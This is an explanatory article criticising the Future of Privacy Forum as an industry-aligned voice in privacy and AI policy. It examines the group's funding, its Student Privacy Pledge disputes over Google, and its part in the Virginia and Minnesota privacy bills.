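# Criticism of the Future of Privacy Forum as an industry-aligned voice in privacy and AI policy

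## The organisation, its funders and the charge against it

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a think tank in Washington, D.C. that works on the law and practice of handling personal data and, increasingly, on the regulation of artificial intelligence. Much of its money comes from companies that collect and use such data. Since its launch in 2008, privacy advocates and journalists have argued that this funding makes it a voice for industry under a neutral name. Since 2024, free-market writers and a Republican senator have criticised it from the other side, accusing it of spreading heavy AI regulation through the states. FPF rejects both descriptions. Its leaders called it "a centrist, independent organization" in its *2020 Annual Report*, and it regards its main work as bringing companies, academics, advocates and officials together to discuss policy.

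### History and structure

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded FPF and launched it in November 2008 at the National Press Club in Washington. According to Nextgov's *A skeptical welcome for online privacy forum*, the group hoped to draw on industry expertise and move "beyond the opt-in/opt-out debate", and its industry ties had already "raised a few eyebrows". Wolf's co-chair, Jules Polonetsky, who is now the chief executive, had been chief privacy officer at DoubleClick, an online advertising firm that Google later bought, and then at AOL. Wolf led the board until March 2024.

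The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a "membership-focused" charity with more than 220 member organisations and offices in Washington, Brussels and Singapore, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). Its staff testify before legislatures, comment on draft rules, publish reports and train officials. For members, they track bills and explain what compliance would involve, and in 2024 they hosted 75 meetings where privacy executives exchanged information. That year FPF also opened a Center for AI, whose founding Leadership Council includes executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as academics, regulators and a Connecticut state senator, James Maroney. FPF says it both supports senior executives and serves as "a public voice for balanced, technology-optimistic policy", and most of the dispute is about whether one organisation can do both.

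Until 2024 the FPF was legally two organisations. The original, formed in 2008, was a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for "social welfare" groups, which may lobby freely. Its sister charity, the FPF Education and Innovation Foundation, was formed in 2011 as a 501(c)(3), so donors can deduct their gifts but the law restricts its lobbying. Siviq's *Future of Privacy Forum*, a profile that republishes tax filings, records that the foundation absorbed the original body in 2024, along with about $3.25 million of its assets. Readers of older accounts need to check which body they cover. In 2020 the original took in $611,909 and the foundation $9,108,065.

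### The first critics

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) attacked FPF within a day of the first press report. Its post quoted a writer at the news site Talking Points Memo, who predicted that companies expecting stricter rules were funding an advocacy group to make sure the rules would not be "too onerous". The ACLU added that nobody had consulted it or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and that neither had heard of FPF before. It found it bleak that companies which had given the government customers' phone records without warrants now wanted to set privacy policy. FPF was days old and had hardly any positions to examine, so these criticisms were inferences from who funded it and who had been left out.

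On 4 December 2008, Mark (2008), in *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack*, named the telecoms company AT&T as FPF's funder and described an opinion piece that Wolf had just published in the *Bangkok Post*. Wolf criticised Google's handling of personal data and advised it to follow the example of companies "including AT&T, Time Warner Cable and Verizon". His law firm represented AT&T, Time Warner and Verizon, but neither Wolf nor the newspaper mentioned these clients or FPF in the piece. Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the online advertising trade body, called FPF "a shill for their sole funder, AT&T". Polonetsky replied that Wolf's remarks did not reflect FPF's views.

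The episode is good evidence that FPF's founder once left out a relevant interest, but poor evidence that AT&T directed FPF. Zaneis was not neutral either, since he spoke for an industry that competed with telecoms companies for control of online advertising. The alliances also changed. By July 2021 FPF listed both AT&T and Google as corporate supporters, and Google had signed the Student Privacy Pledge, FPF's voluntary code for education technology companies. The Interactive Advertising Bureau was giving FPF money by 2022, according to *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022), published by the news outlet The Markup. FPF had some 200 corporate backers, several of them rivals, so calling it a "shill for AT&T" no longer made sense. The later charge is that FPF favours whatever those companies want in common.

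### Four claims, and a yardstick

That charge bundles together several claims, and proof of one often gets taken for proof of the rest.

- Industry pays for FPF. Accounts and supporter lists can settle this.
- FPF's positions match industry's. Here the evidence is FPF's testimony, comments and advice on particular bills, set beside what companies and their opponents wanted from the same bills. Bloomberg Law in 2019 and The Markup in 2022 both investigated its part in state and federal lawmaking.
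- The money causes the match. This is much harder to show, because companies have every reason to fund people who already agree with them. Polonetsky had run privacy programmes inside two internet companies before FPF existed, and he may well have held the same views unpaid. Useful evidence would be a position that moved after a gift, or internal correspondence, or a comparison with similar groups that take no corporate money.
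- FPF appears as a neutral expert and nobody tells the audience who funds it. Transcripts and bylines settle this case by case. It can be true even if no donor ever changed a word, since the harm is that listeners cannot decide for themselves how much to discount what they hear.

FPF has described itself as both an advocate and a neutral party. In a note to its 2017 accounts, it called itself "the leading advocate for business practical approaches to consumer privacy" (Future of Privacy Forum, *Financial Statements*, 2018). In October 2024 it called itself "a neutral convenor" of state lawmakers (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). FPF's defence of its convening work is roughly that an organisation can advocate in one programme and moderate in another. But a lawmaker who knows FPF only as a moderator is missing relevant information about its advocacy.

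"Industry-aligned" here means taking positions that match those of the companies a policy would regulate, whether or not their money is the cause. The label is informative only where companies and privacy advocates disagree. Nearly everyone favours keeping data secure, so agreement on that is not evidence of alignment. Four disputes between companies and advocates come up repeatedly.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies that operate nationally would rather follow one rule than fifty. Advocates usually want federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further, because states have tended to act first. Justin Brookman of the consumer group Consumer Reports told Feathers and Ng that many companies had hoped for a while for "a federal law that preempted everything", and that they turned to promoting weak state bills when Congress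 did not act.

A private right of action lets an individual sue a company that breaks a law, without waiting for a public authority to act. Companies fear many class actions over technical violations. Advocates answer that an attorney general's office can pursue only a few cases a year, so a law that relies on it alone will mostly go unenforced. Feathers and Ng reviewed hearings, public comments and lobbying records in 31 states and found that large technology companies were asking for a ban on private lawsuits, among other things.

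An opt-in rule bars a company from using data until the person agrees, while an opt-out rule lets it use the data until the person objects. Most people leave defaults alone, so the choice of default determines how much data companies end up with. Under opt-out rules, companies prefer that people object site by site, while advocates want one browser setting that every site must honour. The Markup's reporters found the industry pressing for the site-by-site version. At its launch, FPF hoped to move beyond the debate over opt-in and opt-out. An advocate could fairly suspect that this meant dropping the demand for opt-in, but it could also have meant looking for protection that does not depend on people reading notices.

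The last dispute is over who should assess a system's risks. An impact assessment is a company's own written review of the risks of a system it builds or uses, while in an independent audit an outsider examines the system and reports on it. Companies generally prefer to assess themselves and keep the document confidential. Advocates point out that a company with a stake in the result can write a reassuring assessment. The distinction matters most in AI bills, which often require an impact assessment but not an independent audit.

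These disputes are about what a privacy statute should contain, so general support for privacy law does not show which side an organisation is on. Nancy Levesque, then a communications director at FPF, told Feathers and Ng that "FPF supports strong comprehensive privacy legislation". In the same article, a vice-president of TechNet, a technology lobby group, also called for "strong safeguards".

### What the funding records show

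Feathers and Ng found that technology companies made up more than 75 percent of the funders on FPF's supporters page. They also found that two donors accounted for 66 percent of the grant and contribution revenue in FPF's audited statement for 2020. The statement did not identify the donors, and FPF did not respond when the reporters asked who they were. Levesque did reply that large technology companies provide only a "small percentage" of FPF's funding. She said that FPF does not coordinate its policy activities with funders and that "donors do not set our policy agenda".

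In February 2025 FPF was answering a different set of critics, who had pointed to its government grants. In a statement on FPF's website, Polonetsky wrote that he was proud that over 90 percent of its funding came from the private sector. He said the government money paid for training on cross-border data flows and for work on techniques that let researchers analyse data without exposing it, and that none of the money supported work on state legislation.

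FPF played down technology money in one year and advertised private money in another. Both claims can be true because the percentages measure different things. For example, a think tank might have 100 funders and an income of $10 million.

| Funders | Number | Each gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 5 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Other technology companies | 75 | $50,000 | $3,750,000 |
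| Companies in other industries | 15 | $50,000 | $750,000 |
| Largest foundations | 2 | $1,650,000 | $3,300,000 |
| Other foundations | 2 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Government agency | 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Every statement about FPF would also be true of a think tank with the following funding. Technology companies make up 80 percent of its funders and give 42.5 percent of its money. The five large ones give 5 percent of the money, a small share. If the companies' payments are membership dues, grants and contributions total $5 million, and two donors give 66 percent of that, or a third of all income. Private sources, including foundations, supply 95 percent of income.

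If the two biggest cheques had instead come from two of the five large technology companies, on top of their dues, the 66 percent and 95 percent figures would not change, and technology companies would still make up over 80 percent of the funders. But the large companies' share of the money would rise from 5 to 38 percent. Only the "small percentage" statement would become false, and outsiders cannot check it without donors' names and amounts.

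FPF's actual income for 2020 was similarly divided. Its annual report for that year, which combines both legal bodies, gives a total of $9.72 million: $5.09 million in membership dues, $2.55 million in grants, $1.59 million in contributions, and the rest from consulting, event fees and sponsorship. If The Markup's 66 percent refers to grants plus contributions, which is the most likely reading, the two donors gave about $2.7 million, or 28 percent of FPF's total income. If it also covers dues, they would have given about $6.1 million, including nearly $2 million in dues. That figure would fall to about $400,000 if the audit covered only the original body, as the 2017 audit did.

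On the most likely reading, Levesque's answer can be true for 2020 only if the two big funders were not both large technology companies. They may have been foundations. The Gates Foundation's *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation* (2021) records a three-year grant of $900,192, made in July 2019, for work on student data. A second Gates Foundation record lists $450,000 from October 2020 for student privacy training. No public source confirms who the two funders were, and foundation money can also come from technology fortunes. According to Granted AI's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, a profile compiled from tax and federal spending data, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation gave FPF $1 million in 2023 and another $1 million in 2024, the latter about a tenth of that year's revenue. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, co-founded the initiative. Both gifts were for general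 operating support, so FPF could spend them on any part of its work.

The dues are better evidence of industry funding than the two unidentified donors. They made up 52 percent of revenue in 2020, and the roughly 200 corporate supporters that FPF listed in July 2021 were overwhelmingly businesses, trade associations and law firms, with a few nonprofits such as AARP and Khan Academy. The list included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, but also Acxiom and LiveRamp, which trade in consumer data, and Colgate-Palmolive, Nike and Toyota. The 75 percent figure therefore depends somewhat on what counts as a technology company. That definition hardly matters for the yardstick, because a mid-sized advertising firm has as much to lose from an opt-in rule as Google does, perhaps more, and a carmaker can face a class action too.

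According to an undated price list from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), start-ups and nonprofits can join for $15,000. For $35,000 a company gets a seat on the Advisory Board and detailed tracking of privacy legislation, and from $100,000 it can also consult FPF staff on internal programmes and product reviews and receive "strategic guidance" on public policy. FPF says that advisory board members serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse its positions. Its 2020 report also said that its two boards keep its work "independent of any single stakeholder or stakeholder group". The dues support the claim about single stakeholders, since some $5 million spread over 200 supporters averages about $25,000 each, and FPF could do without almost any one of them. They do not support the claim about groups, because FPF would lose half its income without companies.

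The most recent tax filing covers 2024. Siviq's *Fpf Education and Innovation Foundation* lists revenue of $9.86 million, including $9.05 million in "contributions and grants". That category must include dues, because ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation* lists $9.1 million in contributions for 2020, more than twice what FPF itself reported as grants and contributions for both bodies. The total therefore does not show what share industry pays today. Polonetsky's figure of over 90 percent does not show it either, if "private sector" includes foundations. His figure is at least plausible, because Impala's *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation*, a machine-written profile and weak evidence on its own, puts government grants below 5 percent of revenue in 2024. Granted AI's profile lists federal awards that look far larger, including $9.75 million from the State Department alone,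 but those are totals for whole awards, which agencies can pay out over several years.

FPF's 2020 annual report included accounts and a list of supporters, but its 2024 report has neither. The public copy of the original body's last tax return shows the word "restricted" in place of donors' names and amounts. US law allows this, and most nonprofits do the same. Still, Polonetsky promised in February 2025 that FPF would be "fully transparent in our work", and a table of what each member and donor pays would answer most of the questions reporters have asked it.

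The 2024 filing shows how little FPF has in reserve. FPF spent $14.36 million, about $4.5 million more than it took in, and had also made losses in 2022 and 2023. Even with the $3.25 million from the merger, its net assets fell from $1.38 million to $139,194. Part of the decline is bookkeeping, since nonprofits often record a multi-year grant when the donor promises it and the spending when it happens. But with so little in reserve, the organisation could not easily absorb the loss of many members at once. That gives companies leverage over FPF, though the accounts contain no evidence that any company has used it.

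## The Student Privacy Pledge and the complaints that tested it

The Student Privacy Pledge offers evidence of what FPF does when a funder's interests are at stake, which the accounts cannot show. FPF twice had to say publicly whether Google, one of its funders, had broken promises that FPF had drafted.

FPF wrote the Pledge in 2014 with the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body for software companies. Protests by parents and educators had recently forced inBloom to close, a company that wanted to store up to 400 pieces of information about each student in one place. California had passed a strict student privacy law a month before the Pledge, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Student-Privacy Pledge for Ed-Tech Providers Draws Praise, Criticism*. FPF's *K-12 Student Privacy Pledge Announced* quoted an SIIA director calling the Pledge "a clear industry commitment".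 It also said the commitments were meant to "detail ongoing industry practices", so companies were promising, at least in part, to continue what they already did.

### How the Pledge worked

The original text, the Future of Privacy Forum's *K-12 School Service Provider Pledge to Safeguard Student Privacy*, took effect on 1 January 2015. It contained twelve commitments, including promises not to sell student data, not to target advertising at students based on their behaviour, and to run a reasonable security programme. Signing was voluntary. FPF read each applicant's privacy policy and terms of service, asked for changes where they fell short, and put the company on a public list.

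Most of the disputes concerned the first commitment, which said signatories would not "collect, maintain, use or share student personal information beyond that needed for authorized ..." unless a parent or student authorised it. Three definitions below the commitments narrowed its meaning.

- "Student personal information" covered personally identifiable information. It also covered other data, but only if the company collected and maintained it "on an individual level" and linked it to identifiable information.
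- A "school service provider" was a company "operating in its capacity as a provider" of an online service "both designed and marketed" for schools. The same company was outside the Pledge when it provided general-audience products.
- "Educational/school purposes" included developing and improving products, provided the products were "intended for educational/school use".

FPF could remove a company from the list of signatories but could not fine it. The Pledge relied on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for penalties, since the agency can act against deceptive business practices. Signing the Pledge is a public statement about a company's conduct, so a company that signs and then behaves differently deceives its customers. State attorneys general can act under similar state laws.

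### EFF's complaint against Google

Google at first declined to sign, saying that its contracts and policies already showed its commitment to student privacy. It signed in January 2015 after sustained criticism. On 1 December that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to investigate Google. In *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, EFF lawyers Cardozo and Cope argued that Google was breaking the first commitment. They said it kept records of what students did on non-school services, such as YouTube, while logged in with school accounts, offered settings that let school administrators share students' locations with outside websites, and collected students' browsing history through Chrome Sync.

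Chrome Sync copies a user's browsing history, bookmarks and passwords to Google's servers so they appear on any device where the user logs in. Google turned it on by default on Chromebooks, the inexpensive laptops that many schools buy, but left it off by default when people installed the Chrome browser on other computers. According to Cardozo and Cope, Google acknowledged using aggregated and anonymised Sync data to improve its own products. They wanted the FTC to make Google either destroy the data and stop collecting it or leave the Pledge.

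In an FPF statement the same day, Polonetsky said he did not believe the complaint had merit. He said that administrators controlled Sync, that parents or students could change the setting, and that schools relied on it because several students often shared one laptop. He understood that Google did not use the data for behavioural advertising and that all other uses were "aggregated and anonymous".

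This answered only part of the complaint. The usefulness of Sync is a fair reason for collecting the data, but a setting that families may switch off is an opt-out, and the Pledge referred to purposes that somebody had authorised. Cardozo and Cope's harder point was about product improvement, which the Pledge allowed only for products intended for schools, and Chrome is a general browser. They had not alleged that Google used Sync data for advertising. FPF's best argument on product improvement is that aggregated data no longer describes an individual and so falls outside the definition of student personal information. Cardozo and Cope had already replied that each record belonged to an identifiable student when Google collected it. Both readings are tenable. Polonetsky offered no specific argument about the non-school services.

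The complaint may have had one practical effect. EFF said Google had promised to disable a Sync-related setting on school Chromebooks, but Google would not confirm this, according to *Complaint Accuses Google of Breaking Student-Privacy Pledge* (Doran, 2015). The FTC had not publicly taken up the complaint by January 2017, and no public action followed.

### The argument over definitions

In October 2016, when the Pledge had passed 300 signatories, EFF published a broader critique. EFF generally liked the twelve commitments but objected to the Pledge's definitions. Since the Pledge never defined "personally identifiable information", EFF feared that a company could keep a student's search history as long as it removed the name. Regulations under FERPA, the federal student records law, define the term more broadly, to include indirect details that would let someone at the school identify the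 student.

FPF replied the next day in *Student Privacy Pledge Loopholes?*, and it had the stronger argument on this point. It said that any reasonable reading covered indirect identifiers, that it had published this view before, and that nobody would write a pledge whose meaning put signatories in breach of FERPA. A signatory that argued for the narrow reading would have had to contradict the Pledge's drafter. But FPF also said that the FTC would decide what the words meant, so adding a definition would still have been safer than relying on a blog post.

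EFF also criticized the phrase "designed and marketed", which excluded device makers and products that companies sold to schools but had designed for someone else. FPF answered that California's law used the same test, and that a vendor of general products might not know that a school was using them. That lack of knowledge is a good reason not to bind a software firm, but it does not apply to Google, which knows when a student uses YouTube with a school login. EFF had argued that the Pledge should still apply in that case, because only the school login made the data collection possible. According to EFF, SIIA took the opposite view.

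### Mississippi's suit

Jim Hood, Mississippi's attorney general, sued Google in January 2017. He alleged that it tracked students through their school accounts to build advertising profiles, in breach of the Pledge, its own policies and state consumer law. *Mississippi Attorney General Sues Google Over Student-Data Privacy* (Herold, 2017) reported that Hood sought up to $10,000 for every school account in the state. More than half of Mississippi's roughly 500,000 pupils used the service, so the theoretical maximum was above $2.5 billion.

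Hood's office said it had tested several accounts but would not describe the tests, and Herold found nothing in the suit showing that the alleged practices had occurred. But Herold also found privacy specialists who shared Hood's frustration with Google's policies. Bill Fitzgerald of Common Sense Media, a children's media group, called the policies "a maze of overlapping and sometimes contradictory claims".

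FPF responded a day after the filing with *The Student Privacy Pledge is a Binding Legal Commitment*. It said that the Pledge was legally enforceable and that it had "determined" that Google was complying. According to FPF, the Pledge covered only the core school products, such as Gmail, Docs and Classroom. FPF said that an administrator had to opt in before students could use their school accounts on YouTube or Maps, and that although students would see advertisements there, Google did not use data from the core products to target those advertisements.

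The courts spent the next year and a half deciding where Hood could sue. A county judge ruled in September 2017 that the case could stay in Lowndes County, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *Supreme Court upholds Lowndes County as venue*, and a panel of the state Supreme Court refused Google's appeal. The full court also refused it, by six votes to two, on 9 August 2018 (Insurance Journal, 2018). None of these rulings addressed the Pledge, and no publicly reported judgment or settlement has since resolved what it meant.

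### One student, two readings

Suppose a student logs in to a school Chromebook, writes an essay in Google Docs and then watches videos about epilepsy on YouTube, which the school has switched on. Google logs what she watches under her school account. Both sides agree that the Pledge protects the essay, but they disagree about whether it protects her viewing history.

On EFF's reading, the pledge also protects the viewing record. The record is linked to an identifiable student, so it is student personal information, and Google has it only because the school gave her an account. She was not doing schoolwork, so no school purpose required Google to keep the record for its own use, and her parents never authorised that. The administrator allowed access to YouTube, but letting a student watch videos does not authorise Google to use her history. On this reading, Google has broken the first commitment.

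Under FPF's reading, the Pledge does not apply when she uses YouTube, because YouTube is a general-audience site and Google is therefore not acting as a school service provider. How much Google records, and for how long, makes no difference. It seems to follow that Google could use those four videos to choose her next advertisement, as long as it used nothing from Docs or Gmail. What Google did at the time is disputed. Cardozo and Cope reported that Google had told EFF it served targeted advertising in its non-school services. Herold reported that Google, answering a senator's questions, admitted mining students' data on those services but denied using it to target advertisements.

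FPF's interpretation fits the wording better, since the definition applies to a company only as a provider of school services. But the FTC could have agreed with FPF about the definition and still ruled against Google, because the test for deception, in the policy that Cardozo and Cope cited, is whether a statement is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably". Google displayed the Pledge's logo on its page about privacy in schools, and a parent who saw it there could reasonably have assumed that the Pledge covered whatever a child did with a school account.

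### The 2020 version

FPF revised the Pledge in 2020, adding commitments to build privacy and security into product design and to provide resources that taught users how to protect their data. In September 2021 EFF published another critique, whose lead author was Rob Ferrari, then a legal intern there. He welcomed the new commitments but found that neither set a minimum standard. He suggested that a company might claim to have met the design commitment just by having a privacy policy.

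The revised Pledge's new definitions were not much clearer than the old ones. It borrowed its definition of student data from the California law, which relies on the term "personally identifiable information" without defining it. Ferrari pointed out that FPF had itself criticised the law for this. The new text also exempted "de-identified" data without defining the term, so a company might claim the exemption after replacing a student's name with an ID number. One line of the new definition of a school service provider required only that a company market its product to schools, while the next seemed to require that it also design the product for them. FPF could have fixed these drafting faults without asking companies for any new concession, but the limit to school products was deliberate. FPF had defended that limit again in 2020 in *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements*,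 arguing that signing should not require a company to redesign what it sells to the general public.

Ferrari's last objection was that nobody enforced the pledge. FPF had no system for regularly checking signatories, and of the 66 consumer privacy cases the FTC had reviewed since the start of 2018, none was mainly about students.

### Removals and retirement

FPF preferred to correct signatories rather than remove them, because a company that left would no longer be bound by the pledge. In 2018, FPF marked the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, "under review" after an investigation found that it was selling student data. FPF restored the Board's status a year later, once the Board had barred colleges and other partners from passing the data on, as FPF explained in *The College Board's Student Privacy Pledge Status*. The Board kept that status even after Consumer Reports found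 in 2020 that it was sending student data to advertising platforms.

Illuminate Education was the first company FPF expelled from the pledge. Hackers had stolen student records from it around the turn of 2022, and it would not tell FPF whether it had encrypted them all. In August 2022 FPF removed it and referred it to the FTC and the attorneys general of New York and California, according to FPF's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*. In *Illuminate Ed Pulled from 'Student Privacy Pledge' After Massive Data Breach*, Doug Levin, who runs a school cybersecurity group, told the news site The 74 that FPF considered removing companies only after national media had exposed them. The record fits his description, since FPF's second expulsion, of PowerSchool in early 2025, also followed a widely reported breach. PowerSchool had apparently failed to protect the breached account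 with multi-factor authentication, and it sent FPF no further information within the 30-day review period, according to *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*.

FPF retired the Pledge on 25 April 2025, when nearly 500 companies had signed. In its notice, *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025), FPF explained that more than 40 states now had student privacy laws, many of them stricter than the Pledge and all of them binding on companies that had never signed. Its policy chief, John Verdi, added that the Pledge was not built for the problems AI raises, according to *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (Mollenkamp, 2025). Former signatories remain bound for data they collected while they were members. Some critics had called the Pledge an attempt to hold off regulation, though FPF had always said that it was no substitute for better laws. If that was its purpose, it failed, because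 by FPF's own count 19 other states had passed versions of the California statute by 2020.

### FPF as judge of its own code

FPF drafted the Pledge, vetted applicants, told the public what the text meant and decided whom to expel, all while taking money from a company it had to judge. Both of its verdicts on Google came within a day or so and relied on Google's own account of its practices. FPF mentioned no tests of its own. Others still treated its opinion as authoritative. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called EFF's complaint groundless and noted that even the Pledge's drafters "have denounced the allegations". FPF did say that interpretation was a matter for the FTC, but the FTC said nothing, so schools were left with FPF's reading.

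None of this shows that Google's funding determined FPF's decisions, since the pledge's text supported FPF's position on general-audience sites. A ruling against a company on an unclear clause would be stronger evidence of independence, but none of these disputes produced one. Illuminate and PowerSchool were easy cases because one had an obvious security failure and the other would not answer questions. The College Board case comes closest, since FPF's review led the signatory to change its policies. FPF could have avoided much of the suspicion by asking an outside panel to rule on Google.

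FPF's main defence was that a public promise gives regulators something to enforce, and that without the Pledge they would find it "much more difficult" to bring cases. The Illuminate affair later gave this argument some support. In November 2025 New York, California and Connecticut announced settlements with the company worth $5.1 million in total, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* lists the Pledge among Illuminate's security promises and finds that the company engaged in deceptive practices, which Illuminate neither admitted nor denied. It also quotes a 2016 post in which Illuminate said that its signature "will give parents and educators confidence that data privacy safeguards are in place". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent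 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which includes a false advertising claim, also cites the Pledge.

By then FPF had already retired the Pledge, and the regulators had plenty of other grounds for action. New York law and Illuminate's contracts with school districts there both required encryption. The FTC's December 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc*, does not mention the Pledge and rests on the company's privacy policy, its contracts and its poor security. The FTC finalized its order against Illuminate in 2026. The Pledge would have mattered more against a company whose conduct broke no statute or contract. EFF's case against Google depended on the Pledge in this way, and the FTC, which had the power to enforce it, took no public action.

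## Press investigations of FPF's part in privacy legislation

Unlike the Pledge, which bound only companies that signed it, a privacy statute binds most large companies that do business in a state, so its wording matters more to them. Legislators with few staff often rely on outsiders to explain or even write that wording. Bloomberg Law has investigated FPF's part in this work in Congress, and The Markup has investigated its part in the states.

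### Bloomberg Law on the federal debate

Bloomberg Law's *Facebook, Google Fund Groups Shaping Federal Privacy Debate* (2019) traced $1.5 million from the two companies to seven nonprofits that work on privacy, including FPF, over the 18 months to December 2018. The true total was probably much higher, since exact contributions were hard to establish. Two of the other groups were the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that received $760,000 from Google and Facebook in 2018, and Access Now, which campaigns for human rights online and received $208,000. If the total includes those sums, the remaining five groups, including FPF, shared at most about $530,000.

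Bloomberg Law reported that FPF was hosting events to persuade lawmakers to support a federal law that would preempt state privacy laws. FPF also wanted the law to avoid conflicts with foreign data protection rules and to reward companies for internal security and accountability measures. Bloomberg Law judged that these positions were in line with what Google and Facebook wanted, and executives from both companies had asked Congress for preemption.

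Companies and advocates disagree about preemption, so FPF's agreement with companies on it is informative, but how informative depends on what the federal law would contain. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that usually opposes preemption, supported two bipartisan federal bills that included it, in 2022 and 2024. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Caitriona Fitzgerald explained that EPIC disliked those clauses but thought the bills' rules were largely stronger than existing state laws. FPF's support for preemption therefore counts as alignment with industry only to the extent that FPF would have accepted weak rules in exchange.

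Jeffrey Chester, whose Center for Digital Democracy takes no money from Google or Facebook, told Bloomberg Law that donations let the companies influence nonprofits' decisions, "even subtly". Subtle influence is hard to prove or rule out. CDT took far more of the traced money than FPF can have, yet in January 2024 it published *States are Letting Us Down on Privacy*, which Fitzgerald cites as an example of civil society's opposition to the state laws that industry had promoted. So money from these companies does not stop a group from criticising laws the companies like, at least some years later.

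Bloomberg Law also pointed out that Christopher Wolf, FPF's founder and then its board chairman, was of counsel at the law firm Hogan Lovells, whose clients included Google. Wolf had publicly attacked Google in 2008. The tie is a reason for disclosure, but lawyers at a large firm don't necessarily work for all of its clients.

### How Virginia got its law

The Markup's investigation covered the 31 states that had considered a consumer privacy bill since 2021. Feathers and Ng counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working in those states for five large technology companies and two of their trade groups. Seventy-five had links to a single Californian firm. The reporters acknowledged that weak disclosure laws made it impossible to measure how far this lobbying had changed any bill. FPF was not among the organisations whose lobbyists they counted, and their evidence about it comes mainly from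 Virginia and Minnesota.

Virginia passed the country's second general privacy law, after California's. Dave Marsden, its chief sponsor in the state senate, told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act Work Group 2021 Final Report* (2021) records that Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the bill in the lower house, traced it to a bill in Washington State. Virginia left out the facial recognition rules that had helped defeat the Washington bill. Microsoft had lobbied hard for an earlier version of that bill.

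While drafting the bill, Marsden and his colleagues relied heavily on FPF's experts for what he called "neutral answering of questions". The senate's technology committee heard the bill on 27 January 2021, a week after its introduction. *Laboratories of Capture*, a report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the campaign group Issue One, describes the hearing from the video. Marsden introduced Stacey Gray, an FPF lawyer, as someone "not advocating for any position or any industry". He said FPF received money from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, and "some corporate funding". Gray then answered technical questions.

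So the committee heard that companies gave FPF money, but not which ones. Citing a 2021 Reuters investigation, Zeng and colleagues write that Amazon referred Marsden to FPF and told him that it funded the organisation. If that is right, Marsden knew that one company had supplied both the draft and part of the neutral expert's budget, and he did not tell the senators voting on the bill. Marsden gave the introduction, so FPF is at most responsible for not correcting it.

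The law favored companies on several disputed points. It lets people opt out of targeted advertising instead of requiring companies to ask first, and only the attorney general can enforce it. EPIC and the consumer group U.S. PIRG later gave it an F. But these features could have come from the Amazon draft and the Washington bill alone, without FPF. Hayes listed enforcement by the attorney general as one of two strategic choices that got the bill through. Marsden told Feathers and Ng that privacy groups had been "asleep at the switch" and that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything". The groups replied that they could not fight in so many states at once.

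### The implementation committee

The law created a committee to recommend improvements before it took effect in 2023, and Gray received a seat. Feathers and Ng reported that the committee had ten members, none of them from a consumer or privacy group. The committee's final report also lists ten names, but elsewhere it calls Dana Wiggins of the Virginia Poverty Law Center a member. The Virginia General Assembly's membership list for the committee has eleven seats and includes her.

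On that list, the six citizen seats are held by Gray, Wiggins, two industry associations, an aide to US Senator Mark Warner and the Urban League of Hampton Roads, a civil rights group. Wiggins was a consumer advocate by any ordinary definition. She had spent years helping people in debt to predatory lenders, according to the Virginia Poverty Law Center's *Wiggins Receives Economic and Social Justice Award* (2013). The Markup's statement was therefore too strong, though the committee had no specialist privacy advocate unless FPF counts as one.

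In August 2021, the Consumer Federation of America (2021) urged the committee to hear from nonprofit experts "independent of businesses". It objected that the law counted a transfer of data as a "sale" only if money changed hands, and let companies charge people more for exercising their privacy rights. It also wanted to remove the "right to cure", which lets a company escape penalties by fixing a violation after the attorney general gives notice.

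The committee's final list of points partly met the critics' demands. It included a single opt-out setting that companies would have to honour and an end to the right to cure after the first years, both of which Consumer Reports had asked for. Wiggins, the governor's representative and Warner's office also pressed for some form of universal opt-out. Gray appears only twice in the summary of the six meetings, once asking whether the public could send written comments and once supporting sample assessment forms for small companies. Some members doubted that a universal opt-out, the issue that mattered most to advertisers, was feasible. The summary does not name them, so it does not show where Gray stood.

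### The Minnesota hearing

On 27 September 2021, a Minnesota House committee heard testimony on a privacy bill by Representative Steve Elkins. Feathers and Ng reported that Elkins had invited two experts, Gray and Jim Halpert, and that Gray did not discuss FPF's funding from the technology industry in her presentation. The committee's papers listed Halpert only as a lawyer at DLA Piper, but he had also been general counsel of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, a lobby group for technology, retail and advertising companies. He had sat with Gray on the Virginia committee, and DLA Piper also gave money to FPF.

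The agenda of the Minnesota House of Representatives (2021) lists a third invited witness, a former state senator from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes. The House minutes record eleven witnesses. Most of the others represented trade groups, and one came from the ACLU. Legislators heard from an advocate as well as from industry, but they had less reason to discount Gray's testimony than that of, say, the bankers' association.

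This is the clearest failure to disclose in either investigation, because the presentation was Gray's own. One sentence at the start about FPF's funding would have been enough. FPF listed its supporters online, but few people look up such a list during a 90-minute hearing. FPF's reply to The Markup about its funding did not explain why Gray had left the subject out.

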